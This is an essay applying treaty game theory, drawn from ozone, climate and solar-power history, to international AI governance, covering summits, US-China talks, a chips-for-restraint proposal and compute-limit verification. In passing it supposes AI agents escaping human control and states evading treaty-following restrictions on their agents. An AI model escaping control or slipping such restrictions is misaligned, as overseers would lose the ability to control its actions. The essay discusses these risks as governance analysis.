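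Imagine 100 identical countries, each of which can restrain a harmful activity or carry on with it. Restraint costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 1.5, so none does. If k countries sign a treaty and all restrain themselves, each member gains

k − 2.5

A treaty between two countries isn't worth having, because each would lose 0.5. With three members, each gains 0.5, and none wants to leave because the other two would then leave too and the gain would disappear. A fourth country has no reason to join. It already receives 3 from the members' restraint without restraining itself, and joining would leave it with 1.5.

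The treaty therefore stops growing at three members. Each country's restraint brings the world a net gain of 97.5, so the three together bring 292.5. If all 100 countries showed restraint, the total would be 9,750. Each would then gain 97.5, but any one of them could gain 99 by leaving while the others stayed.

Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when countries could gain the most from it, because it takes severe penalties to stop them from free riding. He also warns against judging treaties by how well members comply. Countries keep most of their agreements, but perhaps because they agree only to what they would have done anyway. In the paper's example, all three members of a treaty comply perfectly, but the world gets only 3% of the possible gain.

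### Penalties and cheaper technology

Members of an agreement can press other countries to join by restricting trade with them. Suppose each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.05. With three members, an outsider loses only 0.15 and still won't join. With 31 members, it loses 1.55, which is more than the 1.5 it saves by staying out, so every remaining country joins, but it is hard to recruit the first 31.

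Technology can also change the result by lowering the cost of restraint, but only if the cost falls far enough. At a cost of 1.5, two countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so the treaty shrinks. Below 1, each country gains from restraint even if no others join, so countries no longer need a treaty.

| | Countries that restrain themselves | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty alone, cost of 2.5 | 3 | 292.5 |
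| Trade penalty, after 31 countries join | 100 | 9,750 |
| Cost falls to 1.5 | 2 | 197 |
| Cost falls to 0.8 | 100 | 9,920 |

By the same logic, a more expensive treaty can attract more members. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, consider treaties whose members pay for an independent body to catch cheats. If this costs each member an extra 1 in the example, the treaty needs four countries and the total gain rises to 386. Higher costs also prevent some treaties from forming.

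Trade penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so an outsider may not believe the threat. The table leaves out this weakness.

### Ozone: the rule came first, mostly

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the evidence but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

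CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants worked well and cost less. The household products company S. C. Johnson stopped using them in 1975, three years before the United States banned them in most sprays. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no comparably cheap alternative. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if market conditions or regulation made them worth producing. That September, it publicly supported international limits on CFCs.

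In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont still refused to stop production when three American senators reminded it of its promise in early 1988. The company changed its mind within weeks, after an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Governments then tightened the treaty, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

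Some historians have looked for a profit motive behind DuPont's change of position. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, which were an ordinary commodity and only about 2% of its sales. DuPont also feared that Congress would restrict American producers alone and leave the market to European ones. These motives may explain why it stopped resisting regulation. But its main substitute for the CFC used in refrigerators and car air conditioners cost several times as much, and few customers would have bought it while CFCs remained legal, so the expected profit depended on the prospect of regulation.

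Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol spread. Members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban products made with them. Barrett thinks outsiders believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without restrictions, production would have moved to non-members, a problem economists call leakage. When Russia later threatened to break the rules, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to dissuade it. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries' costs of switching, which Barrett says made it fairer to threaten them with sanctions. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

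Ozone was an unusually favourable case, though. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to Americans, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would have exceeded $1.3 trillion even if no other country had adopted the limits. In the model's terms, the cost of restraint was far below 1 for the largest player.

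Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Climate: a weak treaty and a cheap panel

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for rich countries but had no effective way to make them join or stay. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, went far over its limit and then withdrew. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by not accepting a target for that period.

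The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol all met their first targets, some by buying credits from abroad. Russia and Ukraine met theirs easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto therefore illustrates Barrett's warning about compliance. He thinks its negotiators should have asked what they could enforce before they argued over targets.

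A trade penalty would have been much harder to design for greenhouse gases than for ozone-depleting ones, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases and it is hard to work out how much was released in making each imported product. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also doubted that countries would regard strong trade restrictions as credible or legitimate. He recommended separate but linked treaties on individual gases, and the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol is close to that.

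Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026. The agreement may have encouraged national policies, but it's hard to separate its effect from the effect of a much cheaper way to make electricity.

The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s alone. Each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled, the price has fallen by roughly 20%, a pattern known as a learning curve. If the price starts at P₀, then after n doublings it is

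P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings multiply total production by about 1,000 and cut the price by 89%. The early doublings are hard to fund because solar power still costs far more than coal power. A company that buys panels at that stage helps to lower the price for everyone, including its competitors, so no company has enough reason to buy.

Governments paid instead, as *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), by Gregory Nemet of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes. American research created the modern solar cell, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price. German households and businesses paid for this through their electricity bills, which has cost them more than €100 billion. For much of the next decade, Germany was the world's largest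 market for panels.

China came to supply most of those panels. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded the manufacturer Suntech in 2001 with money from the city of Wuxi. At first, Chinese companies exported nearly everything they made. Local governments offered them cheap land and credit, state banks lent heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, and Beijing set up its own guaranteed price in 2011, as European demand weakened. China's industrial policy therefore expanded an industry that German customers had already made worthwhile.

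In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies that encouraged the market to grow accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. The estimate comes from a cost model, but it fits Nemet's history. Buyers got cheaper panels, while manufacturers kept little of the benefit. Suntech's main Chinese business, for example, went bankrupt in 2013.

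Once solar panels were cheap, profit spread them faster than any treaty had. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. But a cheap substitute doesn't remove a dangerous product from the market. Countries have used much of the new solar power to meet growing demand, and carbon dioxide emissions reached another record in 2025. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, ended nearly all production of CFCs because it both banned them and created a market for their replacements.

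### What the AI summits produced

No treaty on AI resembles the Montreal Protocol, and governments have mostly held summits instead. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* points out that governments have the World Trade Organization for trade but no dedicated forum for negotiating binding rules on AI.

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test models, and the summit commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is one reason so many of them have done so.

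Safety was less prominent at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text was not specific enough about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

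Both countries did endorse the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 others. It was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. Leading developers also promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatories had tripled from 29 at Bletchley, but they were promising less about catastrophic risk, which made this what Barrett would call a broad but shallow agreement.

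The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that their governments' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can either apply the treaty's obligations to those companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems. A country could therefore comply while placing few new duties on a frontier developer.

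*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for stronger agreements, recommends a treaty aimed much more directly at those developers. The treaty would require audits of the largest models and allow an international network of safety institutes to pause development if the risk was too high.

The United Nations has set up two bodies that advise and discuss but can't make rules. A panel of 40 scientists will summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue will bring governments together, with its first meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly appointed the scientists by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A shared account of the evidence could still matter, as it did when DuPont gave in after an authoritative panel of scientists left it little room to dispute the findings.

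### Washington and Beijing

A worldwide treaty may be unnecessary if the two countries with most of the computing power can agree. Barrett stresses that cooperation between two players is very different from cooperation among three or more. When two countries deal with each other repeatedly, each can retaliate in kind if the other breaks a promise. In a larger group, each member is tempted to leave the punishment to others or to renegotiate instead.

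The United States and China have made some modest agreements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this deal as a starting point for further agreements. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

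At a summit in Washington that month, the two leaders made the dialogue ongoing and agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They seem to have disagreed even about the dialogue's name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

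Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing AI (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met there on 19 November, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans would stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

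Barrett's theory would predict that agreements like these are easy to reach. A country gains from receiving a warning about an escaped AI agent and loses little by giving one. Few generals want software to be able to start a war without their approval. Neither agreement requires a company to train a smaller model or delay its release.

Trump and Xi remain apart on that harder subject. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Each had taken a similar position in Washington. Three days before they met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should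 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. China had proposed its own controls on AI exports a month earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

American analysts disagree about how much to ask of China in AI talks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges officials to use the September talks to discuss jointly slowing AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* questions whether Beijing is willing to make strong safety commitments and keep them. Chinese officials could reasonably have the same doubt about the United States, which has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

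### Chips in exchange for restraint

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a bargain between the United States and China. It uses "throttling" to mean American efforts to hold back Chinese AI, including limits on chip exports and tighter security at American laboratories, and "pacing" to mean a slowdown by both countries. Amodei's plan for the industry includes both policies, but the essay argues that China would never accept them together.

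China would do better to refuse a ban on using AI to improve AI if the United States kept restricting China's access to chips. China has fewer chips than the United States, but without a ban it can hope for a breakthrough in algorithms that lets it do more with each one. If it signed, it would give up its best chance of catching up and stay behind for good. China therefore has less reason to sign the more permanent the restrictions look.

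LawAI therefore proposes that the United States let China buy chips on equal terms if China accepts the ban. Until then, the United States would keep its restrictions so that it could offer to lift them. The essay cites as precedent the Cold War treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons. Each side could sign because neither expected the treaty to let the other dominate it.

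In Barrett's terms, access to chips would be a reward for joining, and denying access would be a penalty for staying out, much like the fund and the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. That makes the proposal more realistic than an appeal to shared interests. However, if China bought a million chips and then broke the ban, the United States could stop selling more but couldn't recover the ones it had sold. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce this problem without removing it.

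The offer may also be worth less than LawAI assumes. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he's right, Beijing is already giving up much better chips to become independent of American suppliers, and might not trust a treaty to keep the supply open. But the H200 is a second-tier chip, so we can't infer from weak demand for it what China would give up for the best ones.

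Equality in chips creates a further danger if either country can cheat, because a small secret advantage could decide which of them wins. LawAI's bargain therefore needs better inspection than one that leaves the United States comfortably ahead.

### Could anyone check?

Scientists can detect cheating on the ozone treaty from outside the country responsible. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again within a couple of years.

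Training an AI model releases no gas that inspectors could detect, so they would have to monitor the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would stop work on more dangerous AI while leaving today's useful applications alone. It would limit how much computation a company could use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations easier to hide.

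Limits on calculations are easiest to check when training needs an enormous data centre. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. A thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would reach the limit in 29 days. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, then after three years 37 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and the training run would be far below the legal limit. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters of chips.

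Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could weaken their treaty and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist, but they believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Very few companies can make advanced chips, which supports their case. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Governments could count new chips as they left the factory, though they would have more trouble finding those already sold.

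Inspections also give rivals a chance to spy. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how American companies train their models, and an American inspector might do the same in China. Countries have sometimes avoided this problem by agreeing to treaties without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has none, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. A biological laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, just as a data centre can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model.

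*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states design their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This might allow less intrusive monitoring, though each state would still have to convince the others that it had trained all its agents this way and kept no copies without this restriction. The approach could prevent an official from casually breaking a treaty with an AI agent's help, but a government determined to cheat could train another model.

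### No substitute in the shops

AI has one advantage over climate change as a subject for a treaty, because few countries and companies can build the most capable models. It also has a disadvantage, because making AI safer may require customers to give up some of what they want. This was less of a problem with ozone and solar power. Refrigerators with the new chemical kept food just as cold, and electricity from solar panels was as useful as electricity from coal, although customers paid more for a while.

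A safer AI model might be less capable, and customers and armed forces want capability. Some safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, avoid this conflict and have spread through the industry without a treaty. But nobody yet sells a reliable way to control AI far more capable than people, and no AI company can say when one will be available, as DuPont could in 1986 when it said substitutes for CFCs were about five years away.

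Without a substitute, countries that join an AI treaty would have to give up something valuable for an unknown time. A country might also gain much more by breaking the treaty than it could by selling CFCs, if cheating gave it a lasting military lead. But a government that thought its own AI was likely to escape its control would want to slow down even if others did not, just as the United States had reason to cut CFCs on its own.

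Governments could try to create the missing substitute by paying for it, as Germany paid for solar power. Germany could easily reward success because meters measured how much electricity the panels produced. A subsidy for safer AI would need an equally trustworthy measure of safety, which many current benchmarks don't provide.
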